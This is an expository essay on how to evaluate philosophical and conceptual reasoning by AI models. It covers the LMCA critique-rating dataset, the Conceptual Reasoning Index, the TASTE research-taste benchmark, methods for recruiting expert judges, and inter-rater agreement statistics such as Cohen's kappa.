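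His example was "fish". People once used the word for any animal that lives in water, including whales, and zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes whales. The new concept is less similar to the old usage but much more fruitful, because zoologists can make far more general claims about gilled vertebrates than about all animals that live in water.

Version 2 of the autonomy definition requires a person to endorse the desires she acts on even once she knows how she acquired them. A builder can check the definition's similarity to ordinary usage by collecting forty cases on which people confidently agree, such as a sleepwalker or a patient who refuses surgery after reading about the risks, and counting how many it classifies correctly. To check its exactness, the builder can ask ten readers to apply it separately and measure how often they agree. Counting its conditions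 gives a rough measure of simplicity.

Bad definitions can do well on these checks. "A person is autonomous if she is over eighteen" is simple and almost perfectly exact, and it does badly only on the similarity check. A list of the forty cases with their accepted verdicts would match usage and leave readers nothing to disagree about, but it wouldn't help them judge a new case. A poor similarity score doesn't prove that a definition is bad either, because a good replacement sometimes departs from ordinary usage, as the whale example shows.

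Fruitfulness would rule out the list, but it's the hardest of the four to check. Some general claims about autonomy are empirical, such as the claim that patients seldom regret choices that meet the definition, and researchers can test that by following patients for five years. Others are moral, such as the claim that doctors should respect every autonomous refusal of treatment, and no observation would settle those. Even with "fish", nobody could have measured the new concept's fruitfulness on the day someone proposed it.

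### Clarifying and satisfying

A distinction can take a long time to prove fruitful, and Forethought thinks people are poor judges in real time of whether one has helped them. It warns that training a tool to produce whatever people find helpful could easily make it more persuasive instead of more accurate.

Psychological research gives some support to this worry. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets. The participants then wrote, step by step, how each device works, and rated their understanding again. The second ratings were lower, because trying to explain a device showed people gaps they hadn't noticed. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth.

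In 2008, Deena Skolnick Weisberg and colleagues showed people good and bad explanations of psychological findings and asked how satisfying they were. Some versions included a statement about the brain that added nothing to the explanation. This statement made bad explanations more satisfying to ordinary readers and to students taking a neuroscience course, but not to neuroscience experts.

Neither experiment tested philosophical distinctions, so applying the results to them requires some extrapolation. But a builder can borrow Rozenblit and Keil's method by having readers apply a distinction to a difficult case before asking them whether it helped. If she asked right after they read it, their answers would partly reflect how well the tool writes.

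### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Cooper and colleagues think it is easier to evaluate philosophical arguments than the conclusions they support. Suppose Alice defends utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Bob could reply that people's intuitions about some cases, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley, don't depend only on consequences. He could also say that utilitarianism has problems when the amounts of good are infinite. Nobody can verify whether utilitarianism is true, but both replies are reasonable if Alice hasn't addressed them. If she has limited her claim to finite amounts of good, the second reply is nearly irrelevant.

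The first reply challenges something more central to utilitarianism, but it will always rely on intuition. The second challenges something less central but is easier to make watertight. Cooper and colleagues therefore rate arguments in context and on several dimensions. They point out that few major philosophical debates have been settled, yet both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and philosophy textbooks mostly teach arguments.

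They used this approach to build a dataset called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA). It contains short texts that each defend a position, critiques of those texts, and experts' ratings of the critiques. Many earlier datasets recorded only which of several one- or two-sentence arguments crowd workers preferred.

One of the positions is a supposed counterexample to the common view that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from premises that only describe what is. In the example, Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline, and everything she believes is true, so Bertie has that duty. Its author says that both premises are purely descriptive.

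According to one critique, the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, and someone who thinks nobody has any moral duties could accept it. A better critique is aimed at the second premise. For the argument to work, that premise has to imply that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim.

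Three experts rated both critiques from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 rated the bad one:

| Dimension | What the rater judges | Bad critique: experts | Bad critique: Claude Opus 4 | Good critique: experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0 to 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 |
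| Correctness | How much of what the critique says is true | 0 to 0.2 | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity | Whether a careful reader can tell what it means | 1 | 1 | 0.9 to 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 to 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.95 to 1 |

The model acknowledged that the first premise describes a belief, but then treated the "ought" inside the belief as part of what the premise asserts. Cooper and colleagues consider this a fairly typical failure, in which a model reaches a wrong conclusion with little reasoning. They found that models reason more thoroughly and avoid some of these mistakes when the prompt includes worked examples.

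A critique's centrality multiplied by its strength gives the share by which it should reduce the confidence of someone who had found the position compelling. Suppose a position says that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that Z is true if either of them is, so Z has a 75% chance. Refuting X would lower Z to 50%, a third less than before, so an attack on X has a centrality of one third. If the attack only halves the probability of X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is one sixth, which lowers Z from 75% to 62.5%.

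Raters often can't tell how to divide a fault between a critique's centrality and its strength. For example, a critic might say that a voting system fails an important test when the test is trivial. One rater could call the critique central but weak, and another could call it strong but aimed at an unimportant claim. Cooper and colleagues therefore use only the product of the two scores when they compare ratings.

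Under the rubric, raters give an appeal to authority, such as saying that most philosophers reject a view, no credit for strength. They also give little credit for a point that anyone who held the position would already know, such as that a policy might have downsides. If a position is ambiguous, raters mainly consider the plausible reading on which the critique does worst. For the overall rating, they start with the product of centrality and strength, then adjust it for insight, errors and clarity.

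### How closely the raters agreed

The September 2025 version of the dataset had 951 critiques of 442 positions. The positions came from books, blogs, students' coursework and other sources, and AI models wrote about half of the critiques. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings. Each rating took 5 to 15 minutes for short texts. At ten minutes each, all the ratings would have taken about 240 hours of expert work.

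To compare two sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues use a weighted average of the differences between them:

*loss = 0.5 × overall + 0.2 × (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × clarity + 0.1 × correctness + 0.05 × dead weight + 0.05 × single issue*

Each term is the absolute difference between the two ratings, so lower is better. For the bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument, Claude Opus 4 differed from Cooper by 0.9 on the overall rating, 0.9 on the product and 1 on correctness, which gave a loss of 0.73. Its average loss over 933 critiques was 0.242. If the human rater rates a critique's clarity below 0.5, the formula counts only clarity and the overall rating, because her other ratings of a text she can't follow mean little.

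Oesterheld and Cooper both rated 209 of the critiques. Oesterheld's ratings had an average loss of 0.139 against Cooper's first ratings. OpenAI's GPT-5, the best model at the time, had a loss of 0.208 on the same critiques. Two other raters also came closer to Cooper than GPT-5 did.

The researchers also ran a more careful test on 52 critiques. Four people rated all of them and two others rated some, without seeing one another's ratings. The raters then met for seven or eight hours to discuss the results. They were told to change a rating only in response to a specific argument, not merely because others disagreed. Before the discussion, the raters' average losses against the final group average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127. Afterwards, they ranged from 0.058 to 0.069. GPT-5's loss was 0.169.

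These figures slightly overstate how well the humans did, because each person's rating is part of the average it is compared with. A person's distance from the average of the other ratings would be roughly a fifth to a third larger, depending on how many people rated the critique. The experts would still do much better than GPT-5.

Much of the initial disagreement came from different readings of the texts, and most large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters largely agreed on the strength of a critique despite holding opposite views about its conclusion, which is good evidence for rating arguments separately from conclusions. Cooper also improved her ratings a lot on her own. Rechecking them before the discussion reduced their loss against the final average from 0.123 to 0.077, though she had made some of the first ratings under earlier versions of the rubric.

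Three large disagreements remained. One was about a critique of the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique was that it's odd to call someone unfree to walk if the government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. They disagreed about how compelling the comparison was, and nobody had a further argument that could settle it.

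### How well AI models judge arguments

A simple measure of error can reward a model for hedging. If experts rate every critique either 0 or 1 and a model is right 80% of the time, its average squared error is 0.20 if it answers 0 or 1, but 0.16 if it answers 0.2 or 0.8. On the real data, only a few leading models had a lower squared error than a rule that gave every critique the average rating, just over 0.3.

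Cooper and colleagues avoid this problem with a second measure that depends only on how a model ranks critiques of the same position. If the model puts two critiques in the wrong order, its loss is the difference between the expert's ratings of them. If it ties them, its loss is half that difference. Suppose an expert rates three critiques 0.95, 0.35 and 0.05, and a model rates them 0.6, 0.7 and 0.1. The model misorders only the first two, for a loss of 0.6, so its average loss over the three pairs is 0.2. The loss for misordering two critiques that the expert rated 0.45 and 0.43 would be only 0.02.

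On this measure, GPT-5 had an average loss of 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random guessing. Newer and larger models generally did better, but extended reasoning, in which a model works through a problem at length before answering, made little difference. It improved Claude Opus 4.1's loss from 0.090 to 0.086 and worsened Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Both changes were small compared with the uncertainty in the results.

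The researchers' best guess is that developers had trained this kind of reasoning mainly on mathematics and programming, and that the skill didn't carry over to philosophy. This favours the doubters in the disagreement between Carlsmith and Bowkis about whether training on checkable tasks will help with conceptual ones. However, the prompt told every model to think step by step, so the study compared ordinary reasoning with extended reasoning, and it covered only models from 2025 or earlier.

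In August 2026, Cooper and colleagues made LMCA the main part of their Conceptual Reasoning Index. LMCA, which had by then grown to 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings, makes up 60% of the index. The consistency test ACCoRD and DTBench, a set of decision-theory questions, make up 20% each. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, a model's LMCA score in the index is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average ratings, multiplied by 100. Ratings that are consistently too high therefore don't lower a model's score, as long as they rise and fall with the experts'.

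Even a perfect judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, because the experts' ratings are noisy. If each rating is the critique's true quality plus independent noise, then the correlation between true quality and the ratings is the square root of the share of variation that comes from quality. A correlation of 0.85 implies a share of 0.85², or about 72%, so noise accounts for the other 28%. The researchers expect perfect scores of about 100 to be possible on the other two tests, which gives the index a ceiling of

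*0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91*

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had the best score as of 10 August 2026, at 73.6 (95% confidence interval ±2.1 points). The leading companies' scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, with no sign of levelling off, so the best score is probably higher by now. The researchers loosely estimated that models would start to reach the ceiling on LMCA in about a year. The index sometimes ranks models differently from other benchmarks. Claude Fable 5, for example, was Anthropic's top model on many outside benchmarks but scored below Opus 5 here.

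Models have almost reached the maximum score on DTBench. Its questions concern Newcomb-like problems, in which an agent's choice is evidence about what a predictor or a copy of the agent has done. In Newcomb's problem, a player can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. The benchmark has 407 questions with correct answers, and Fable 5 got 98% of them right. Random guessing would get 40%, according to Epoch AI.

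Another 130 questions ask about attitudes, such as whether to take one box or both, and the index leaves them out because they have no objectively correct answers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), a paper on cooperation between AI models, gives examples of both kinds. One capability question asks whether someone about to face the predictor should wear a sleep mask if the boxes are transparent. An attitude question asks whether to cooperate with an exact copy of oneself in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

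Near-perfect scores on DTBench therefore show that models can work out what follows in a strange situation, but not that they can tell which theory of decision-making is right. Researchers can also detect a change in a model's attitudes without being able to tell whether it is an improvement. In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to avoid large gambles. Its agreement with evidential decision theory, which treats a choice as evidence about the world, fell from 63% to between 48% and 57%, depending on the version of the training. Agreement also fell in a version trained to seek risk, so the training method may matter more than the attitude it was meant to teach.

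### What the ratings leave out

Cooper rated all but 16 of LMCA's 1,461 critiques and supplied about two-thirds of the ratings. Relying on one careful person keeps the standard consistent, and the tests with other raters show that her judgements aren't eccentric. But a tool trained on the dataset would also learn her reactions to cases like the one about legs, where she was the outlier.

The estimated ceiling of 85 allows for noise but not for shared bias. If all the experts undervalue a certain kind of argument, a model that also undervalues it will score higher than a model that judges it correctly.

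Models may also be able to score well without understanding the arguments. Cooper and colleagues warn that the model-written critiques in their dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long critiques the researchers wrote themselves are almost always strong. They hide the source from raters, but it's often obvious from the style. A model could therefore learn to recognise the researchers' prose, so anyone who trains a tool on the dataset should test it on critiques by new authors.

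"Clarity" has a narrower meaning in the rubric than in "conceptual clarification". It measures whether a careful reader can tell exactly what a critique means, so a dense but rigorous proof gets full marks. The bad critique of the Aunt Dahlia argument also scored 1 for clarity, since anyone can tell what it claims. The dataset contains no ratings of whether a new distinction helps people think.

A builder could still use the method indirectly by treating each definition of autonomy as a position and collecting the best critiques of it she can find. If strong critics find a counterexample that refutes version 1 but only minor faults in version 2, she has some reason to prefer version 2. However, this favors definitions that are hard to refute, and the hardest to refute may be those that say very little.

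Ratings of individual arguments can't simply be combined to reach a conclusion, because the arguments may overlap. Suppose a position faces three critiques, each of which alone should halve a believer's confidence in it. Her confidence should fall to an eighth of its original level if the critiques are independent, but only to half if all three express the same intuition in different words. The ratings are the same in both cases, because raters assess how much each critique would change the mind of someone who hadn't yet thought of any of them.

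The strength of an argument can also depend on the rest of the debate. One position in the dataset says that choosing a deaf embryo during fertility treatment is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique relies on the view that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for some particular person. The deaf child would otherwise not have existed, so on this view the choice made no one worse off and was not wrong. Many people find the view compelling at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. The raters tried to weigh the critique's immediate appeal against those objections, and they didn't always agree on how much weight to give each.

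### Measuring clarity by its effects

A more direct approach is to test what people can do with a clarification that they couldn't do before. A builder could randomly assign readers to version 1 of the autonomy definition, version 2 or no definition, and then have every reader judge new cases. But the hard cases have no answer key, and readers who agree more may just be applying the same bad rule.

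A tool's builder can get around the lack of an answer key by planting errors in arguments herself. Consider this argument: "Patients have a right to autonomy. A patient who has been misled is not autonomous. So this patient has no right to refuse treatment." In the first sentence, "autonomy" means a right to decide, while "autonomous" in the second describes the quality of a decision. The builder wrote the argument to switch meanings, so she knows the correct answer. She can mix such arguments with sound ones and count how many each group classifies correctly.

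The experiment needn't be large. Suppose readers normally classify 60% of the arguments correctly, and a good distinction raises this to 70%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the builder needs about 350 independent answers per group. If each reader judges 20 arguments and answers from the same reader have a correlation of 0.1, she needs about 1,020 answers, or 52 readers, per group. She should give another group a distinction that is equally elegant but unrelated to the planted errors. If readers call both distinctions helpful but only one improves their answers, she can tell which one clarifies the arguments and which is merely satisfying. The test covers only confusions she already knows how to plant, so it would miss the value of a distinction that revealed a new one.

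Another test uses an AI model as the reader. Bowkis and colleagues propose having an AI system condense a large body of research into a few new papers that capture what researchers have learned. A separate model then tries to predict the original research's conclusions from the condensed version alone, and the condensed version is scored on how well the model does. They suggest training systems to do well on this measure, so that human reviewers would have less to read. They haven't yet tested the proposal.

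The same idea could help assess a clarification in a field with plenty of findings. Suppose a model predicts the results of 100 experiments with a Brier score of 0.24 without a summary, 0.20 with the standard summary and 0.16 with one that uses a new distinction. The new distinction seems to organise the results better. The comparison without a summary is necessary because some of the results may have been in the model's training data. The builder also has to limit the length of the summaries and test them on results their writers hadn't seen. Otherwise, the best summary would be a list of the answers.

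This lets a builder measure part of what Carnap meant by fruitfulness, but a text can score well by agreeing with research that is wrong. A good summary of nineteenth-century physics would have helped a reader predict physicists' mistaken conclusions about the aether. There are fewer findings about autonomy to predict, though a builder could use court rulings on whether patients were competent to refuse treatment. A definition that predicted those rulings would capture how judges use the concept, including any mistakes they make. A text that helps another model may be unreadable to people, so the builder would need to test it on human readers too.

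## Collecting human labels that carry information

If a builder asks three philosophers which definition of autonomy is clearer, she will get three verdicts even if the question has no answer. The verdicts are useful only if they depend on the definitions and not just on whom she asked. She can test this by asking a second group the same question separately and counting how often the two groups agree.

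In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied whether AI models can recognise good proposals for AI safety research without anyone carrying out the research, as TasteVal requires. They had an AI model write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and asked ten researchers to judge them. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a second researcher agreed only 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. After several rounds of work on the labels, agreement reached about 77% on the 92 pairs they kept.

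### Choosing the judges

*Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes how Forum AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, recruits its expert panels. It cites a 2009 paper in which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein concluded that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regularities to learn and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Experts often lack that feedback on tasks without an answer key. For example, a research mentor sees how the projects she approved turned out, but she rarely learns what would have become of the ones she rejected. A builder should therefore ask what feedback a candidate has had, as well as how many years she has worked.

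Goldfarb and colleagues favour people whose conclusions other professionals regularly challenge. Candidates work through practice cases before joining a panel, some with agreed scores and some deliberately ambiguous, so that the company can see how carefully they reason.

Planted errors can show whether judges are paying attention. In *ENGTRACE*, Gull, Safder and colleagues (2025) asked engineers to review templates for generating engineering problems. They gave each engineer 30 templates mixed with four they had deliberately broken, without saying which. The engineers rejected the broken ones in all 60 cases. That is reassuring, although planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones.

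A panel can also be too narrow, and a high agreement rate won't reveal this, because people with the same training tend to agree. The ten researchers in TASTE came from a fellowship programme and a research centre, had between six months and four years of experience, and sometimes judged proposals outside their own specialities. Finding out how much of their taste was specific to those two places would require a panel recruited elsewhere.

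### Writing the rubric

A rubric tells judges what to assess and what each score means. Without one, a 3 from a generous judge may mean the same as a 2 from a strict one. Baig and colleagues tied their five-point scale to familiar comparisons. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, a 3 meant something a research fellow might suggest over lunch, and a 5 meant the work of an experienced full-time researcher.

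They also told the researchers not to mark a proposal down for naming the wrong dataset, since whoever carried it out could easily change that. Researchers were to judge each proposal on its merits, not on how closely it answered its question, and to call two proposals equal if they had no real preference. The researchers judged everything as though it were 1 February 2026, so that work published later wouldn't make an idea look stale.

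People can disagree about labels even when they have a detailed rubric. For *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), people labelled astronomy questions by what had become of them and by the status of their premises. They had worked examples and an ordered decision procedure, but two people chose the same label only 41% to 44% of the time. The paper recommends fewer labels, criteria that a reader can check, and a minimum level of agreement between people before using the labels to score a model. A builder can check for this problem by trying her rubric on thirty items before labelling three thousand.

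### Independent verdicts, with confidence

Judges should give their first verdicts without seeing anyone else's, because otherwise agreement may just be copying. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) adds that judges should ideally not know what result the researcher expects, and that researchers who check their own tools should shuffle the order of the items.

Pre-filled answers can also make reviewers less independent, though this is less obvious. The two reviewers in *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026) checked existing labels on 200 conversations about legal problems instead of labelling them from scratch. This let both reviewers cover the whole set, but the paper acknowledges that the existing labels may have influenced them. If both reviewers miss the same wrong label, they are counted as agreeing. A builder who needs to save time this way can insert some wrong labels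 on purpose and count how many the reviewers correct.

In TASTE, four researchers independently judged the proposals for each question. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong so that Baig and colleagues could set aside the guesses. Confidence ratings help only if they vary and if the confident verdicts are more reliable than the others. One of the five raters in *Plausible Is Not Proven* (2026), a study of why AI systems misjudge distances in photographs, worked quickly and marked every item "medium", which left no way to filter that rater's verdicts by confidence.

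### Discussion and revision

The four researchers then split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and each researcher revised her own scores. Two people who have just talked for an hour may agree out of politeness or because one of them argues better, so Baig and colleagues compared every verdict with those of the two researchers in the other pair.

The table shows how often the other pair agreed:

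| Confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| Any | 53% | 49% |

Discussion did not raise agreement overall, but it seems to have changed what "strong" meant. Before talking to a colleague, confident researchers were hardly more likely than unconfident ones to hold opinions that others shared. Afterwards they were much more likely to, perhaps because the conversation had shown them which of their opinions they could defend. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so pooling their opinions doesn't explain the improvement.

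The evidence for this is weak, though. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, and if these were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 80%. The rise from 59% to 68% could easily be luck. The rise from 53% to 68% is less likely to be luck, although 68% was the best result from several combinations.

The researchers may also have needed more time. For every 15 proposals, each researcher spent 90 minutes alone and 60 minutes in discussion, or about ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the *TASTE* announcement doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion. Even at that pace, the judging took about 90 hours of researchers' time, or roughly an hour for each pair in the final benchmark.

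When judges revise their scores, they need a rule about what should move them, such as LMCA's rule that only a specific argument counts.

### What filtering costs

Baig and colleagues kept a pair of proposals only if one researcher was strongly confident about both after discussion and had scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference became the correct answer, or gold label. The two-point rule raised agreement on proposals for the same question from 68% to 83%, but cut the number of comparisons from 58 to 18.

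They recovered some of the loss by pairing proposals written for different questions, which the common five-point scale made possible. This gave 166 pairs in all, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so a model's rating of that proposal could have affected its results on about a quarter of the benchmark. After they limited each proposal to ten appearances, 92 pairs remained.

The remaining pairs are also easier to judge. A two-point gap separates a typical language-model idea from one that a research fellow might have, but a mentor choosing among three decent proposals has to weigh smaller differences. A tool could get all 92 pairs right and still be no help to her. If builders keep only the cases experts are sure about, they will learn little about the cases where people most want advice.

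Filtering also changes whose judgement the labels represent. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 gold labels; three, including that one, supplied 79; and four supplied none. People differ in how readily they call themselves confident, so filtering by confidence partly selects for temperament. A builder can spot this shift by counting each judge's labels before and after filtering.

### Validating on other judges

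The last step is to compare the finished labels with the verdicts of judges who had no part in making them. For TASTE these were again the researchers in the other pair. They agreed with the gold labels 77% of the time on the 85 pairs where they had a preference. A majority disagreed with the gold label on 16 pairs, and Baig and colleagues rightly kept those pairs, because dropping them would have raised the measured agreement without improving the labels.

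The 77% agreement figure is still uncertain. Agreement fell to about 70% on the 52 pairs that didn't involve the four most frequent proposals. The same researchers' verdicts had also been used to show that the filters worked, so the figure may be slightly too high. Baig and colleagues think it is more likely to be slightly too low, because they often had to combine scores from two people who use the scale differently. Verdicts from new judges could settle which is right.

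They then tested 19 AI models, whose scores ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 60% for Claude Fable 5. If 19 people each tossed a coin for all 92 pairs, the worst would typically score about 40% and the best about 60%, so the range alone is not evidence that any model can do the task. But Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer, which suggests it may have been doing more than guessing. All these models date from July 2026 or earlier.

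Low agreement can also be mistaken for an interesting result. In a separate exercise without confidence ratings or discussion, researchers compared human-written proposals with AI-written ones and preferred each about half the time. This tie doesn't show that the AI's proposals were as good, because the researchers also agreed with one another only about half the time. They might have produced the same tie even if one group of proposals had been better.

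### Correcting for chance

Two judges who answer at random will sometimes agree, and they will agree often if both usually give the same answer. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

*κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)*

Chance agreement is how often the judges would agree if each answered at random but kept their own overall proportions of yes and no. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect, 0 when it equals chance agreement, and negative when it is below chance.

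Suppose two philosophers each decide whether 100 proposed definitions clarify anything. Both say yes to 40 and no to 30. The first alone says yes to 20, and the second alone to 10. They agree on 70%. The first said yes 60% of the time and the second 50%, so chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.7 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.4. The table compares them with two philosophers who approve of nearly everything:

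| | Both yes | Both no | Only the first yes | Only the second yes | Agreement | By chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced judges | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | 70% | 50% | 0.40 |
| Generous judges | 68 | 2 | 15 | 15 | 70% | 72% | −0.06 |

The generous judges agree just as often, but their agreement is not evidence about the definitions. For TASTE, where chance agreement is 50%, the successive agreement rates of 53%, 68% and 77% correspond to kappas of about 0.06, 0.36 and 0.54.

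Kappa can be misleadingly low when nearly all the items really do deserve the same verdict. The reviewers in *Legal Guidance in the Wild* agreed 96.5% of the time on whether a conversation sought legal guidance, for a kappa of 0.927, and 94.9% of the time on whether its topic label was correct, for a kappa of 0.561. They marked 94% of the topic labels correct, so chance alone would have produced about 89% agreement (0.94² + 0.06²), which left little room to do better. Gull and colleagues had the same problem with their engineers, who approved almost every template. A version of kappa for several judges gave 0.589, while a statistic less sensitive to lopsided verdicts gave 0.914. A builder should report the raw agreement and the proportion of each verdict alongside kappa, so that readers can tell whether a low kappa comes from careless judges or from uniform items.

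### Agreement and accuracy

When judges disagree on a question that has a right answer, at least one of them is wrong. If two judges disagree on 23% of such yes-or-no questions, their error rates must add up to at least 23%. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) points out in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety* that complete agreement rules out nothing, since the judges could all be right or all be wrong.

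To estimate judges' accuracy from how often they agree, a builder has to assume something about their errors. The convenient assumption is that the errors are independent. If each judge picks the better proposal with probability *a*, two judges agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Agreement of 53% then implies that each is right 62% of the time, and agreement of 77% implies 87%. On this assumption, even the discouraging first TASTE figure contained some information, and a majority vote of 27 judges who are each right 62% of the time would be right about 90% of the time.

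Independence is a strong assumption, however. Suppose each judge's score for an item is its true quality plus two errors. One error is her own and has a variance of 1. The other is a shared bias with a variance of 0.25, which pushes every judge's score for a given item the same way. When *k* judges average their scores, only their own errors shrink:

*variance of the average's error = 0.25 + 1/k*

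The error is 1.25 with one judge, 0.5 with four, 0.35 with ten and 0.26 with a hundred. It never falls below 0.25, however many judges the builder recruits. Going from one judge to ten removes almost three-quarters of the error, but increasing the number to a hundred removes only about a quarter of what is left, at ten times the cost.

Shared bias also makes the judges look better, because it makes them agree more. If true quality has a variance of 1, the shared bias raises the correlation between two judges' scores from 0.50 to 0.56 but lowers the correlation between a judge's scores and true quality from 0.71 to 0.67. A builder who selects judges, rubrics or items for high agreement may therefore be selecting for shared bias.

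Biologists made this kind of shared error when counting human chromosomes. In the early 1920s the zoologist Theophilus Painter concluded that human cells have 48 chromosomes, although he noted that his best cells showed only 46. *History and evolution of cytogenetics* (Ferguson-Smith, 2015) reports that at least 40 studies confirmed his count of 48 over the next 33 years. In 1956 Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan showed that the number is 46.

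The forty confirmations were weaker evidence than forty independent ones would have been, because chromosomes were hard to study in the tissue sections biologists used and anyone who counted them knew what number to expect. Better technique alone didn't remove the error. In 1952 Tao-Chiuh Hsu accidentally discovered that a dilute solution spreads chromosomes apart, which later helped Tjio and Levan count them. But *A History of the Discovery of Random X Chromosome Inactivation* recounts that Hsu reported 48 chromosomes in 91 of 124 spleen cells and in all four skin cells, and the correct 46 in only 11 cells. The mistake came to light because biologists could count the chromosomes again, but a panel whose members share a mistaken idea of what makes a definition clear might never find anything that corrects it.

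### Psychiatrists and fact-checkers

Disagreement is easier to act on when a builder knows its cause. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 pieces of mental-health advice from AI models. They used a rubric with eight five-point scales, which they had practised using in a 90-minute session. Even so, only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected differences between the answers, and the rest came from the psychiatrists. They differed more over answers that risked encouraging suicide than over answers about attention deficit disorder.

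The psychiatrists differed most on "boundaries", or how clearly an answer conveyed the AI's limitations. One gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2. Another gave 170 answers a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2. Averaging those scores to 3 would match neither psychiatrist's standard. In an interview afterwards, the stricter psychiatrist explained that she gave high marks only if the AI explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. Her colleague was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

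Jafari and colleagues trace such differences to three coherent approaches to psychiatry. One of the psychiatrists put avoiding harm first, another cared most about whether a user would seek help, and the strict one stressed users' cultural circumstances. The researchers doubt that more training would produce agreement without pressing someone to give up a defensible view.

The numbers support the claim that the psychiatrists differed consistently, but the explanation for those differences is less secure. There were only three psychiatrists, and they described their approaches after rating the answers, when it is easy to find a principle that fits the ratings. None of them rated the same answer twice, so the study can't show how much of the remaining variation came from each psychiatrist's own inconsistency.

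Part of the dispute about boundaries also looks avoidable. Whether an answer states that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help are both matters of fact. If the psychiatrists had answered those two questions separately, they would probably have agreed on both. They would still have disagreed about whether an AI must say what it is every time, but that is a single policy question that could have been identified without collecting 360 ratings.

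Wilde, Fisher and colleagues (2026) had more success with better rules in *NewsBench*, a benchmark also from Forum AI that scores AI models' answers about the news. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. When experts sorted cited sources into six types, alpha was 0.74 under the first guidelines and 0.82 after a revision. The new guidelines also made sense to experts who hadn't helped revise them, who reached 0.83.

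The experts agreed least about whether claims were true. Alpha was 0.39 for factual accuracy and 0.72 for political neutrality. Part of the reason may be that only a fifth of the factual claims were false. If each expert marked about that many false, an alpha of 0.39 corresponds to raw agreement of roughly 80%. The experts also wrote down their reasons, and most of their disagreements were about how strictly to read a claim. One claim was that "most states" openly say the UN Security Council has a serious legitimacy problem. Two fact-checkers can find the same government statements and still disagree about whether they amount to "most".

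The high agreement on neutrality, 0.72, also needs careful interpretation. Senior experts had turned neutrality into a flowchart that sorts questions by type and then applies different rules to each type. The agreement shows that others can follow the flowchart, but not that the flowchart captures neutrality. Wilde and colleagues acknowledge that reasonable people could define neutrality differently.

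The experts' factual labels can also be unreliable. Senior fact-checkers reviewed more than 200 claims that experts had marked true and an AI judge had marked false. In 60% of them, the AI judge was right or the claim was open to real doubt. For example, one answer said that "all restrictions" on Iran's missile programme had expired when some remained.

### When to resolve a disagreement and when to report it

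Baig and colleagues recorded the TASTE discussions and had an AI model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. The shares are therefore approximate, but they show how different the remedies have to be:

| Cause of the disagreement | Share | What a builder can do |
|---|---|---|
| Different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique will work elsewhere | 23% | Record both expectations and test them if possible |
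| Different weights on importance, feasibility and novelty | 21% | Collect a separate score for each |
| Other reasons | 19% | |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% | Let the judges compare notes and correct the score |
| One researcher didn't know of earlier work | 9% | Supply a summary of earlier work |
| Both found the text confusing | 6% | Rewrite or drop the proposal |
| Unclear how far the proposal answers its question | 5% | Clarify the rubric |

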